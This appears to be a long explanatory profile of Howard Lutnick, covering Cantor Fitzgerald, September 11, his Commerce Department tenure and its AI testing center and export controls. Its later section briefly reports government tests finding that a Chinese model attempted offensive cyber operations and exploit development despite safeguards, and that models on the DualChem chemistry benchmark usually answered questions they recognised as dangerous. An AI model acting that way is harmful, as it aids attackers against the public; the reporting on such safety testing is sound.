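# Howard Lutnick: from Cantor Fitzgerald chief executive to US Commerce Secretary

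## Who is Howard Lutnick, and how did he build and rebuild Cantor Fitzgerald?

Howard Lutnick (born 1961) is an American businessman and, since February 2025, the 41st US Secretary of Commerce. Before entering government, he ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald for more than three decades and rebuilt it after it lost 658 employees in the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2024 he co-chaired Donald Trump's presidential transition. In December 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* describes criticism of him over AI chips from the American company Nvidia that may have reached China.

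Much of the Commerce Department, including the census, the weather service and the patent office, has little to do with AI. But the department also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate companies. NIST houses the federal center that tests advanced AI models, known since autumn 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces export controls, which require a government license to send certain goods or technology, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. Commerce also has an office that spends money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States.

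### Haverford and the rise at Cantor

Lutnick grew up in Jericho, on Long Island. His mother died of cancer while he was in high school, and his father died during his first week at Haverford College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. The college's president, Robert Stevens, waived his fees. Lutnick graduated with a degree in economics in 1983 and has since become Haverford's largest benefactor, with gifts totaling $65 million by October 2014.

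After working briefly as a currency broker, Lutnick joined Cantor Fitzgerald the same year as a protégé of its founder, B. Gerald "Bernie" Cantor. Within about 18 months he was running the division that invested the personal money of Cantor and his associates. Lutnick traces his rise to a 1986 deal. Financial Advisor reported in a 2018 profile that he persuaded Cantor to buy into Burlington Resources before the railroad Burlington Northern spun it off, and that the firm and its founder made $150 million.

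Lutnick became president and chief executive in 1990 by some accounts, but 1991, the year given by Fortune (2025) and Ballotpedia's *Howard Lutnick*, is the better date. The earlier year probably comes from Cantor's decision in December 1990 to make Lutnick his successor in the event of Cantor's death. Lutnick took over in 1991, after the firm's sitting president had tried and failed to push him out. His official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Howard Lutnick*, gives his age at the time as 29, so he must have taken over before his birthday in July.

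The business he took over was mainly an inter-dealer broker, a firm that matches trades between banks and other large dealers, usually without revealing who they are. Bonds have no central exchange, so a bank that wants to sell a large block has to find a buyer among its rivals. If it calls them under its own name, they learn that it has a lot to sell and lower their bids. The bank therefore uses a broker, which gathers bids and offers from many dealers, shows the prices without the names, and collects a commission for matching a buyer with a seller. The broker's income depends on how much trading it handles, and a leading broker is hard to displace because dealers prefer the one with the most bids and offers.

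Cantor was a leader in trading Treasury securities, the bonds of the US government. In 2001 it handled more than 70 percent of all Treasury trading, according to Susanne Craig's 2011 New York Times profile of Lutnick, reprinted by Haverford College. Other estimates are about a quarter of daily trading. The figures may differ because one counts the whole market and the other counts only trades between dealers.

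### The fight with Iris Cantor

Bernie Cantor had been on kidney dialysis since 1990. In 1992 he turned the firm into a partnership with a succession plan. If he became unable to run it, control would pass to CF Group Management, a company Lutnick headed. Cantor went into the hospital in December 1995. His wife Iris, a former stockbroker, obtained power of attorney over his affairs, and Lutnick responded by invoking the succession clause. She then announced, in her own name and her husband's, that she had fired Lutnick, but he refused to leave.

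Each side sued the other in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. Lutnick argued that the founder, Bernie Cantor, was ill and legally blind and could no longer act as managing partner, so control had to pass under the plan. Iris Cantor charged that Lutnick had usurped control of the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). WatersTechnology's *But Wait, There's More* (1996) reports that the trial ended in a settlement after less than two days of hearings, so no judge decided whether Bernie Cantor had been fit to run his firm. Lutnick kept management control, and the Cantor family kept a stake as limited partners, who share in the profits without running the business. Bernie Cantor died that July, Lutnick became chairman, and Iris Cantor barred him from the funeral.

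The feud continued after the settlement. Iris Cantor also controlled Market Data Corporation, a former department of the firm, and that company built an electronic Treasury trading system for a new competitor. Cantor Fitzgerald sued in April 1998 to stop the launch. Steele (1998), the judge in the case, thought that the partnership agreement clearly banned competition by limited partners and that the firm would probably win at trial. But he found that it had established only one of the three conditions for an immediate injunction. Awkwardly for Lutnick, Steele also noted that Cantor, the dominant Treasury broker, did not yet have a fully interactive electronic system of its own.

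### eSpeed

Cantor began electronic trading of Treasury futures in September 1998. In March 1999, after a $250 million investment, it opened eSpeed, a network on which dealers could trade government bonds by computer. Lutnick took eSpeed public that December, but Cantor kept control.

eSpeed's *Form 10-K* for 2007, its annual report to regulators, sets out the commercial logic of electronic trading. A broker on the telephone earns his commission on an obscure, seldom-traded bond because he knows who might want it and can talk two hesitant parties into a deal that would not otherwise happen. Every dealer already knows what a heavily traded Treasury bond is and only needs to hear that somebody wants to buy or sell at a certain price. A computer can pass that on faster and more cheaply. eSpeed charged transaction, license and fixed fees and did not trade on its own account. Some of Cantor's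 brokers feared that the system would eventually eliminate their jobs, and by the filing's reasoning, those who handled Treasuries had cause to worry.

### September 11, 2001

Cantor had its headquarters on floors 101 to 105 of the World Trade Center's North Tower. The hijacked plane struck floors 93 to 99, and the people above had no way out (Thier, 2024, *Donald Trump’s commerce secretary pick Howard Lutnick is a Wall Street titan*). Everyone in the Cantor offices died, including Lutnick's younger brother Gary. The firm lost 658 of its 960 New York employees, or 69 percent, from a worldwide staff of about 2,100. Lutnick was taking his son to his first day of kindergarten.

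Cantor was trading again 47 hours later. It had set up a backup computer site in Rochelle Park, New Jersey, after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and had more recently added a second backup link through London. Several technology staff who understood the systems survived because they had a meeting outside the office that morning or had slept in after a late night. Deseret News reported that about 50 employees gathered in Rochelle Park and worked almost around the clock, napping on the floor. Lee Amaitis, who headed Cantor's 750-person London office, helped reroute trades. An outside company, ADP, connected the London system to the American settlement systems, which exchange bonds for money after two parties agree a trade. The bond dealers' trade association then decided to reopen the market for a shortened session on Thursday, September 13, largely because Cantor's computers were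 ready. Lutnick told reporters that he had left the decision to his staff.

Cantor's recovery was uneven. Its Treasury business could run on eSpeed almost without brokers, but its corporate, mortgage and municipal bond desks depended on people, and Cantor closed them, along with its offices in Paris and Frankfurt. Richard Repetto, an analyst at another firm that had lost staff in the attack, thought eSpeed had in a way saved Cantor. eSpeed's results support this view. The Washington Times (2002) reported that eSpeed made $7.8 million in the last three months of 2001, its first profitable quarter, compared with a loss of $5.2 million a year earlier.

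### The dispute over pay

Two days after the attack, Lutnick wept on national television and promised to look after his employees' families. Within days, before anyone knew how many had died, he stopped paying employees who were missing. Most accounts date this to September 15. The families objected that the firm was presuming their relatives dead. ABC News' *Cantor Fitzgerald CEO Keeps His Word* recounted that he then said health benefits would also end at the close of the month. One widow told the broadcaster Connie Chung that she was disgusted. According to CNN (2002), families had no idea what was going on.

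In his defense, Lutnick told Craig a decade later that "it was just math," because the people who earned the firm's money were dead and there was none left to pay with. Cantor was losing a million dollars a day even before the cost of payments to the families. Lutnick has also argued that no bank would have backed a company that kept paying the two-thirds of its New York staff who had died. By his account, keeping the firm alive was the only way to raise money for the families.

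On September 19 he made a more definite promise, that Cantor would give the families 25 percent of its profits for five years and pay for their health insurance for ten. (Thier gives ten years for the profit share, but that is the length of the health coverage.) Relatives objected that a quarter of nothing was nothing. In October Cantor sent out more than $45 million in bonuses, and by Lutnick's account the complaints stopped because the checks were larger than the salaries had been. It is unclear how a firm with no money in mid-September could pay that sum a month later, though it may have already set aside money for bonuses.

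The first payment under the profit pledge, in early 2002, came to nearly $5 million. Craig's profile, which Haverford College reprinted, reports that each family received roughly $175,000 over the five years, while Cantor and the official biography give a total of $180 million. The figures are consistent if the total includes health care. Payments of $175,000 to 658 families make about $115 million, and ABC News reported in October 2001 that health insurance would come out of the pledged 25 percent of profits, with the families sharing the rest. A separate relief fund, run by Lutnick's sister Edie, paid out another $17 million. Thier also reports that Lutnick gave $90 million from his own savings, but that figure needs some caution because neither Craig's profile nor the official biography mentions it.

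Several of Lutnick's sharpest critics changed their minds. Susan Sliwak, who had attacked him on television in October 2001 after losing her husband, told Craig ten years later that Cantor had done everything it said it would. Irene Boehm, another widow, thought the early doubts about his sincerity had been overblown. Lutnick also hired experts from the University of Chicago to argue for larger awards from the federal victims' fund, and he told NY1 (2016) that he had offered a job to every child of the dead. He kept his financial promises, but his critics' first complaint is harder to answer, because it was about how quickly he cut the pay and how little he told people who were still searching the hospitals.

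In December 2013 American Airlines and its insurers agreed to pay Cantor $135 million for lost property and business, a settlement that caused trouble inside the firm. Some employees expected the money to go to the families or into the firm's general funds. Fox Business' *9-11 Settlement Distribution Stirs Ire Among Cantor Insiders* reported that, according to one participant, Lutnick told senior executives on a call that most of it would go to the partners. Insiders widely believed that he was the largest partner.

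### BGC and Newmark

By the end of 2002 Cantor again had about 750 people in New York. Two years later Lutnick and Amaitis split the business. Cantor kept investment banking and the trading of large blocks of stock, while the brokers who matched trades between dealers moved to a new company, BGC Partners, named for Bernard Gerald Cantor's initials. The split let BGC raise its own money. Cantor went into debt for the first time, borrowing almost $400 million for BGC, which bought other inter-dealer brokerages and added 1,000 brokers in 2005 alone. In April 2008 BGC merged with eSpeed in a $1.3 billion deal that combined the telephone brokers and the electronic network in one company, with Lutnick as chairman and chief executive.

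He then moved into property. BGC bought the commercial real estate firm Newmark Knight Frank in 2011 and the assets of another, Grubb & Ellis, in 2012. The combined business, Newmark, listed on Nasdaq in late 2017, and BGC later spun it off. In 2013, BGC agreed to sell its electronic Treasury marketplace to Nasdaq's owner for up to $1.23 billion. BGC later returned to Treasury trading with a new platform, FMX, whose partners include several of the largest banks. In its results for the end of 2024, BGC Group (2025) reported that FMX handled over 30 percent of the Treasury trading done through open electronic order books.

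Lutnick ran all these companies at once, and their dealings with one another led to the largest of the lawsuits. In 2017 BGC, which had outside shareholders, paid $875 million for Berkeley Point, a real estate lender owned by Cantor, which Lutnick controlled. Shareholders sued for $400 million. The Delaware court applied its strictest test, which requires defendants who were on both sides of a deal to prove that the process and the price were fair. In August 2022 it ruled for Lutnick and Cantor on every count. Defendants seldom win outright under that test, according to *Latham Helps Cantor Fitzgerald and Howard Lutnick Defeat US$400 Million Lawsuit* (2022), published by Lutnick's own law firm, Latham & Watkins.

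Other shareholder suits were settled without a decision on the merits. One concerned a $50 million bonus that Newmark gave Lutnick for its stock market listing. He settled it on undisclosed terms days before his Senate confirmation hearing, according to The Real Deal's *Howard Lutnick settles lawsuit with Newmark over $50M bonus* (2025). Another challenged a merger between View and a Cantor "blank-check" company, a shell that raises money from investors before looking for a business to buy. Cantor and Lutnick agreed to pay $12 million, according to Law360's *Cantor, Lutnick OK $12M Deal To End View Inc. Suit In Del*.

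How Cantor paid its own people also caused resentment. Former partners sued the firm for withholding money due to them after they went to work for competitors. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the firm's right to do so because the partners had freely agreed to those terms. When BGC launched a hostile bid for another broker, GFI Group, in 2015, opponents handed out fake "Howie Dollars" bearing Lutnick's face and a warning that they would never pay out.

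Regulators' actions against the group were small compared with its revenue. In 1997, Cantor paid $14.7 million to settle a private suit over trading practices while denying wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 More Brokerages to Settle in Trading Suit*. In 2012, Britain's financial regulator banned a senior BGC executive from the industry after a court found that he had led an unlawful scheme to poach a rival's brokers and had been untruthful about it in evidence. In the case closest to Lutnick's departure, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Cantor $6.75 million in December 2024. It found that two of the firm's blank-check companies had told investors they had held no substantive talks with possible merger partners, although Cantor staff had already begun such talks. Cantor neither admitted nor denied the findings.

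BGC took in $2.26 billion in 2024 and had more than 4,000 employees, executive Sean Windeatt said on the *BGC Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. Fortune counted more than 14,000 employees across the whole group in February 2025, which leaves roughly 10,000 at Newmark and Cantor combined. By Thier's figures, Lutnick's economic stake in Cantor had grown from about 25 percent to about 60 percent over two decades. When he left for Washington in February 2025, his son Brandon became chairman and his son Kyle became executive vice chairman.

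## How did he get from Wall Street to the Commerce Department?

Lutnick was a lifelong Democrat until 2016, when he registered as a Republican. He has called himself a fiscal conservative and a social liberal, and has said he left because the Democrats had moved too far left. He had donated to both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), the record of his confirmation hearing, contains his own list of political gifts, including $25,000 in 2015 to a group supporting Jeb Bush for president, $32,000 to a committee of the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer a week before the 2016 election, and $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee a month after the election. WBHM's *Trump picks Wall Street investor Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary*, citing OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, also lists Hillary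 Clinton's 2016 campaign as a recipient. Lutnick has attributed his Clinton donations to his wife, but his list covers her gifts too and shows none to Clinton.

He had known Trump since about 2000 from New York charity galas, and he began raising money for him ahead of the 2020 election. A fundraiser he hosted in May 2019 brought in more than $5 million. In August 2024, 130 guests at his house in the Hamptons gave $15 million in one evening. The Forward's *Howard Lutnick, Trump Commerce Secretary pick, is Jewish billionaire* puts his fundraising for the whole 2024 campaign at $75 million, plus $10 million of his own. The donations on his Senate list roughly match the second figure, with $9 million to Make America Great Again Inc. and $2 million to Turnout for America, both outside groups supporting Trump. Lutnick said Israel was a large part of the reason for his new enthusiasm.

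### The transition and the contest for the Treasury

In August 2024 Trump made Lutnick co-chair of his transition team, alongside Linda McMahon, a former wrestling executive who had run the Small Business Administration in Trump's first term. A transition team prepares a new administration before it takes office. Much of the work is recruiting for the thousands of government jobs that change hands with the presidency, and Lutnick took charge of recruitment. He also gave the transition organization $600,000.

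Lutnick's main test for candidates was loyalty to Trump. In October 2024 he wrote on X that Trump needed "allies in his administration, not staffers undermining his agenda," and that he had approached the top 150 Republicans in the country for help. He called the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind the Project 2025 plan for a second Trump term, "radioactive." He was more welcoming to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the vaccine critic who later became health secretary. After a meeting of more than two hours, Lutnick publicly backed Kennedy's request for the government's vaccine data.

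Lutnick kept running Cantor throughout. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by WBHM, he worked for the firm from 6:30 to 9 a.m. and from 4 to 10:30 p.m., and for Trump in between. Lutnick denied mixing the two roles, but separate hours don't show that he kept them apart, since he was helping to choose officials who would regulate his own companies.

Lutnick himself wanted to be Treasury secretary, and within a week of the election the choice had narrowed to him and Scott Bessent, a hedge fund manager. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a close Trump ally, publicly backed Lutnick. Hussein (2024), in *What to know about Howard Lutnick, Trump's pick for commerce secretary*, quotes Musk's post calling Bessent "a business-as-usual choice" and promising that Lutnick would "actually enact change." Lutnick's own campaigning seems to have hurt him. Beltran (2024), in *Trump taps billionaire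 crypto booster Cantor Fitzgerald CEO Howard Lutnick*, reported that his eagerness was annoying Trump and described Commerce as a consolation prize. Trump briefly considered other financiers before choosing Bessent for the Treasury. The two men clashed again in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. Tian (2026) recounts the company's case in *After Jensen Huang is Howard Lutnick the prime target*.

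Trump announced Lutnick as his choice for commerce secretary on November 19, 2024. He said Lutnick would "lead our Tariff and Trade agenda" and have direct responsibility for the Office of the United States Trade Representative, a separate agency which negotiates trade agreements. That would have made him more powerful than most commerce secretaries. Two months later, Lutnick described a more modest role to senators. He wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that the trade representative's legal powers remained unchanged and that Commerce would play "a coordinating role." By June 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was leading the talks with India and Mexico, while Lutnick kept the tariff and investment work that Commerce itself administers.

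### His case for tariffs

Lutnick argues that other countries shut out American goods with high duties, subsidies and unfair rules, and that the United States should use tariffs to make them stop. He also expects tariffs to bring factories home and to raise money that would otherwise come from taxes. At a rally in Madison Square Garden in October 2024, he used the America of 1900 as a model, with "no income tax" and only tariffs. He prefers tariffs on whole countries to tariffs on particular products. He told senators that if Washington taxes Mexican tomatoes, Mexico will tax American corn, and farmers in both countries will suffer.

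Hussein notes that mainstream economists mostly regard tariffs as an inefficient way to raise money or promote prosperity. Importers pay the tax and usually pass at least part of it on to their customers. The aims also conflict, because a tariff that persuades a country to open its market stops raising money once the government lifts it. At his hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked Lutnick to promise that prices would not rise. He conceded that a particular product might cost more but called it "nonsense" that tariffs cause inflation, arguing that India and China had the most tariffs and no inflation. Even if he were right about those two countries, the comparison would prove little, because a new tariff raises prices once, while inflation is the rate at which they keep rising.

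### The confirmation hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Lutnick on January 29, 2025, after Vice President JD Vance introduced him. Lutnick told the senators that the money for the September 11 families had come from his employees' salaries, rather than from the firm's profits as Cantor had pledged. Axios (2025), reporting from the hearing, noted few policy specifics, and senators spent much of the session on broadband, radio spectrum and fisheries.

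AI came up several times. Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which put in doubt the future of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up at NIST under Biden. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the institute one of the few parts of AI policy that nobody was arguing about and asked what would replace it. Lutnick said Commerce's cybersecurity standards were the best in the world and proposed a similar "light-touch" approach to standards for AI. Schatz said he was not attached to having an institute but still could not tell what the government would do instead.

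Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Lutnick in writing whether he would support NIST's work on both AI standards and tests of reliability and safety. He replied that NIST "should ensure American leadership on AI standards" and promised to work with her on legislation, but did not mention testing. Standards set out how developers should build or check a system, while tests show what a particular model can do.

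He was much more definite about China. That week DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed investors with a model it said it had built very cheaply, and Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value. Lutnick said DeepSeek had relied on Meta's openly available AI and on large numbers of Nvidia chips, and that China had got around the rules. "Stop using our tools to compete with us," he said. He wanted to back export controls with the threat of tariffs, so that "when we say no, the answer is no." He compared controls without tariffs to a game of whack-a-mole, in which China is blocked in one place and gets through in another.

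Democratic Senator Warren and Republican Senator Hawley agreed in a letter after the hearing that DeepSeek showed export controls had failed, but they put much of the blame on the Commerce Department. They said it had given in to corporate lobbying and taken too long to close a loophole, which let Chinese firms stockpile chips such as Nvidia's H800. Threats and tougher policing may deter smugglers, but they do nothing about chips that a company bought legally before the rules changed. Lutnick gave little sign of how he would write those rules. When Cantwell asked in writing what would happen to the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, he said he could not predict it.

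Lutnick gave the CHIPS Act guarded support, calling it "an excellent downpayment" on bringing semiconductor manufacturing back to America but saying he wanted to review it. When Senator Tammy Duckworth asked him to commit to paying out all the department's promised grants on time, he agreed only if he could add the words "rigorously" and "as efficient as possible."

The Senate confirmed him on February 18, 2025, by 51 votes to 45, with two senators from each party not voting. He took the oath of office on February 21.

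### What he sold, and to whom

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in government matters that directly affect their own finances. It treats the interests of a spouse or minor child as the official's own, but not those of an adult child. All four of Lutnick's children were adults when Trump nominated him, so he could pass his business to them and still satisfy that law.

Lutnick's ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics published, required him to resign from Cantor, BGC and Newmark on confirmation. He then had 90 days to sign contracts selling his stakes for a fixed sum. The transfers could wait for regulators' approval, but he would receive no economic benefit from the stakes after signing. Unless he obtained authorization, he also had to stay out of any specific matter involving one of the firms until a year after he resigned or until he no longer owned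 part of it, whichever was later. This mattered because BGC held sizeable government contracts, as CBS News reported. He also agreed to avoid matters that would directly affect the ability of two family trusts to repay money they owed him.

At the hearing, he described the plan more simply, saying that he would sell "all of my assets, everything," that someone else would lead the businesses, and that he would therefore have no conflicts of interest. His sons Brandon and Kyle took over at Cantor.

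The sales followed on May 19, 2025, the last day allowed. Reuters reported that Lutnick agreed to transfer his Cantor stake to a group of outside investors and to trusts for his adult children, which Brandon controls. BGC bought back 16.4 million shares directly from him for about $151.5 million, at the average market price over three days, according to Finance Magnates' *BGC Group Buys Back $151M in Shares from US Commerce Secretary* (2025). Newmark likewise bought back just under 11 million for $127 million, according to Bisnow's *Newmark To Buy Out Lutnick For $127M As Commerce Secretary Divests*. Lutnick could defer the tax on his gains by reinvesting the money in approved assets.

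Cantor said the transactions complied with Howard Lutnick's ethics agreement. But InvestmentNews' *Commerce chief Howard Lutnick divesting ownership in Cantor Fitzgerald* reports that Cantor remained the controlling shareholder of both BGC and Newmark, so Brandon Lutnick now heads a group that controls all three companies. Although the arrangement removes most of Howard Lutnick's direct financial interest, he still runs a department whose decisions can affect his children's wealth.

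### Tether and the department's deals

Cantor's work for Tether drew the sharpest questions at the hearing. Tether issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, and holds reserves to back it. Cantor managed most of those reserves, including more than $80 billion in Treasury securities by October 2024. Cantwell cited analysts' estimates that as much as $19 billion in Tether could involve illicit activity by North Koreans, Russians and Chinese. Lutnick answered that blaming Tether was like blaming Apple because criminals use its phones, and that Tether cooperates with American law enforcement.

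When she asked whether he or Cantor had ever owned part of Tether, he said that Cantor had no equity in the company, and then that Cantor held a convertible bond. The distinction is thin, because a convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so Cantor stood to gain if Tether became more valuable. Lutnick also told the committee that issuers should submit to audits and back their dollar stablecoins entirely with Treasuries. These rules would be a reasonable protection for customers, but they would also create work for firms that manage Treasuries, as Cantor does.

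Democrats have since raised concerns about deals closer to his department. In a letter, Warren and Representative Dean asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to review whether Lutnick was breaking ethics law to promote data centers that would profit his family. The family plausibly has an interest in the industry, since Lutnick advertised in July 2024 that Cantor specialized in advising data center businesses. But the request does not establish that he acted improperly. At his hearing, Lutnick said that selling his holdings would leave him with no conflicts.

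In July 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked how the mining company USA Rare Earth had chosen Cantor as lead agent for a private share sale and how much Cantor had earned from it. The sale was connected to a Commerce Department agreement to invest in the company. Cantor and the department both denied that the firm had taken part in negotiations over the government's investment, but their denials did not cover its earnings from the share sale.

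Before November 2026, the main calls for Lutnick's resignation concerned Jeffrey Epstein rather than these deals. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, had lived next door to Lutnick in Manhattan. In October 2025, Lutnick said he had decided two decades earlier never to be in a room with Epstein again. BBC News and the Associated Press reported that files made public in January 2026 showed later contacts. In February, Lutnick acknowledged to a Senate committee that he and his family had lunch on Epstein's private island in 2012. Members of both parties criticized him, and some called on him to resign. He told House investigators in May that the visit was brief, that he saw nothing improper, and that his earlier remark meant only that he wanted no personal or professional relationship with Epstein. The White House continued to support him.

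## What has he done with the government's AI testing center?

Lutnick inherited the center as the US AI Safety Institute, whose future he had left open at his confirmation hearing. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, to study the risks of AI and give guidance on reducing them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, agreed to work with the institute on safety tests of their major models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also emphasized watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so people can identify it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

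### A new name and new duties

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. He did so "under the direction of President Trump," a phrase NIST (2025) repeated to its advisory committee a week later. The White House therefore at least approved the change, but it is not known whether the idea came from Trump's staff or Lutnick's.

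The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also help write security guidelines and voluntary standards, and work with other agencies on their tests. Much of this was not new. AISI had already formed a taskforce with the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency and others to test models for national security risks, and CAISI was still expanding it in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

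Two other duties had more to do with international rivalry. CAISI would assess "adversary" AI systems, including how capable they were, how widely other countries were adopting them and whether they contained backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in). It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That duty could conflict with its testing, because if CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign government could cite the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI was supposed to oppose.

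In his part of the statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security." He gave no example, and AISI is a poor one because it had no power to regulate. He then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards," so he still treated national security as a reason to test them.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing in an opinion piece a month later that the government was turning away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competition. The statement's wording supports Carvao's view, since "safety" appears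 only in the institute's old name and watermarking is gone, although the list of tests supports Carson's. The center's later work is better evidence of its direction than the statement is.

### What the center tested

CAISI kept testing AI models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, the Miami Herald reported. That day the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allowed the center to examine their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. But later in May, the department without explanation removed the section of its website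 about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The CAISI evaluations that members of Congress cite are of Chinese models. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, under a headline that included the words "shortcomings and risks," and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Republican senator Budd (2026) credited the center with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

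In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes their preliminary finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). This finding is about attempts, which may still fail.

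The company Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test, with the center and published it in October 2026. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, chosen by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level training. The test uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, to measure how much a model helps a novice and whether it holds back when it should. Many existing tests instead use plainly harmful requests and check whether the model refuses.

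Scale tested about 30 leading models on the first AI benchmark from its partnership with the center. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The partnership dates from February 2025, when the center was still AISI, so the project is good evidence for Carson's view that the mission continued.

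But Carvao was at least partly right about the priorities. Public reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models protect users, but they also help American companies compete. Public accountability did suffer, although that happened a year after Lutnick's announcement and on the White House's instructions.

### Burns, Fall and the order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he was out within four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then fighting with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon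 unrestricted use of its technology. The Post's version is easier to believe, because Commerce had chosen Burns itself and gave no reason for dropping him.

The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. At about the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to share in managing CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to The Information, which spoke to a senior Commerce official.

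On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

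The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. CISA was also poorly prepared for new work, having lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

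A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal attributed the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue its tests and share the results within the government. It is not known whether Lutnick supported or resisted the pause. Budd addressed his protest to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick in, which suggests he thought they were in charge.

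Budd argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and that the NSA and CAISI could work side by side. The case for secrecy is reasonable when a report would show attackers which model to use and for what, but much weaker for reports on Chinese censorship, which CAISI was supposed to publish "as appropriate" under Trump's own AI action plan. Khanna complained to Lutnick in August that the center had stopped including such findings in its evaluations of Chinese models. The pause was also not total, since NIST posted the preliminary Kimi K3 assessment on its website in July.

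### Lutnick's controls on Anthropic

Three days after the Journal's report, Lutnick took his most forceful action on AI models. In a letter dated June 12, he ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he cited export control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

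American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took the models offline. Lutnick, who had complained a year earlier about regulation in the name of national security, was now imposing it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Transformer found that CAISI staff seem to have tested a model days before it went offline and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, but that neither appears to have affected the decision. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong," according to Mitchell in *SCOOP*. CAISI was under instructions not to publish its own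 account.

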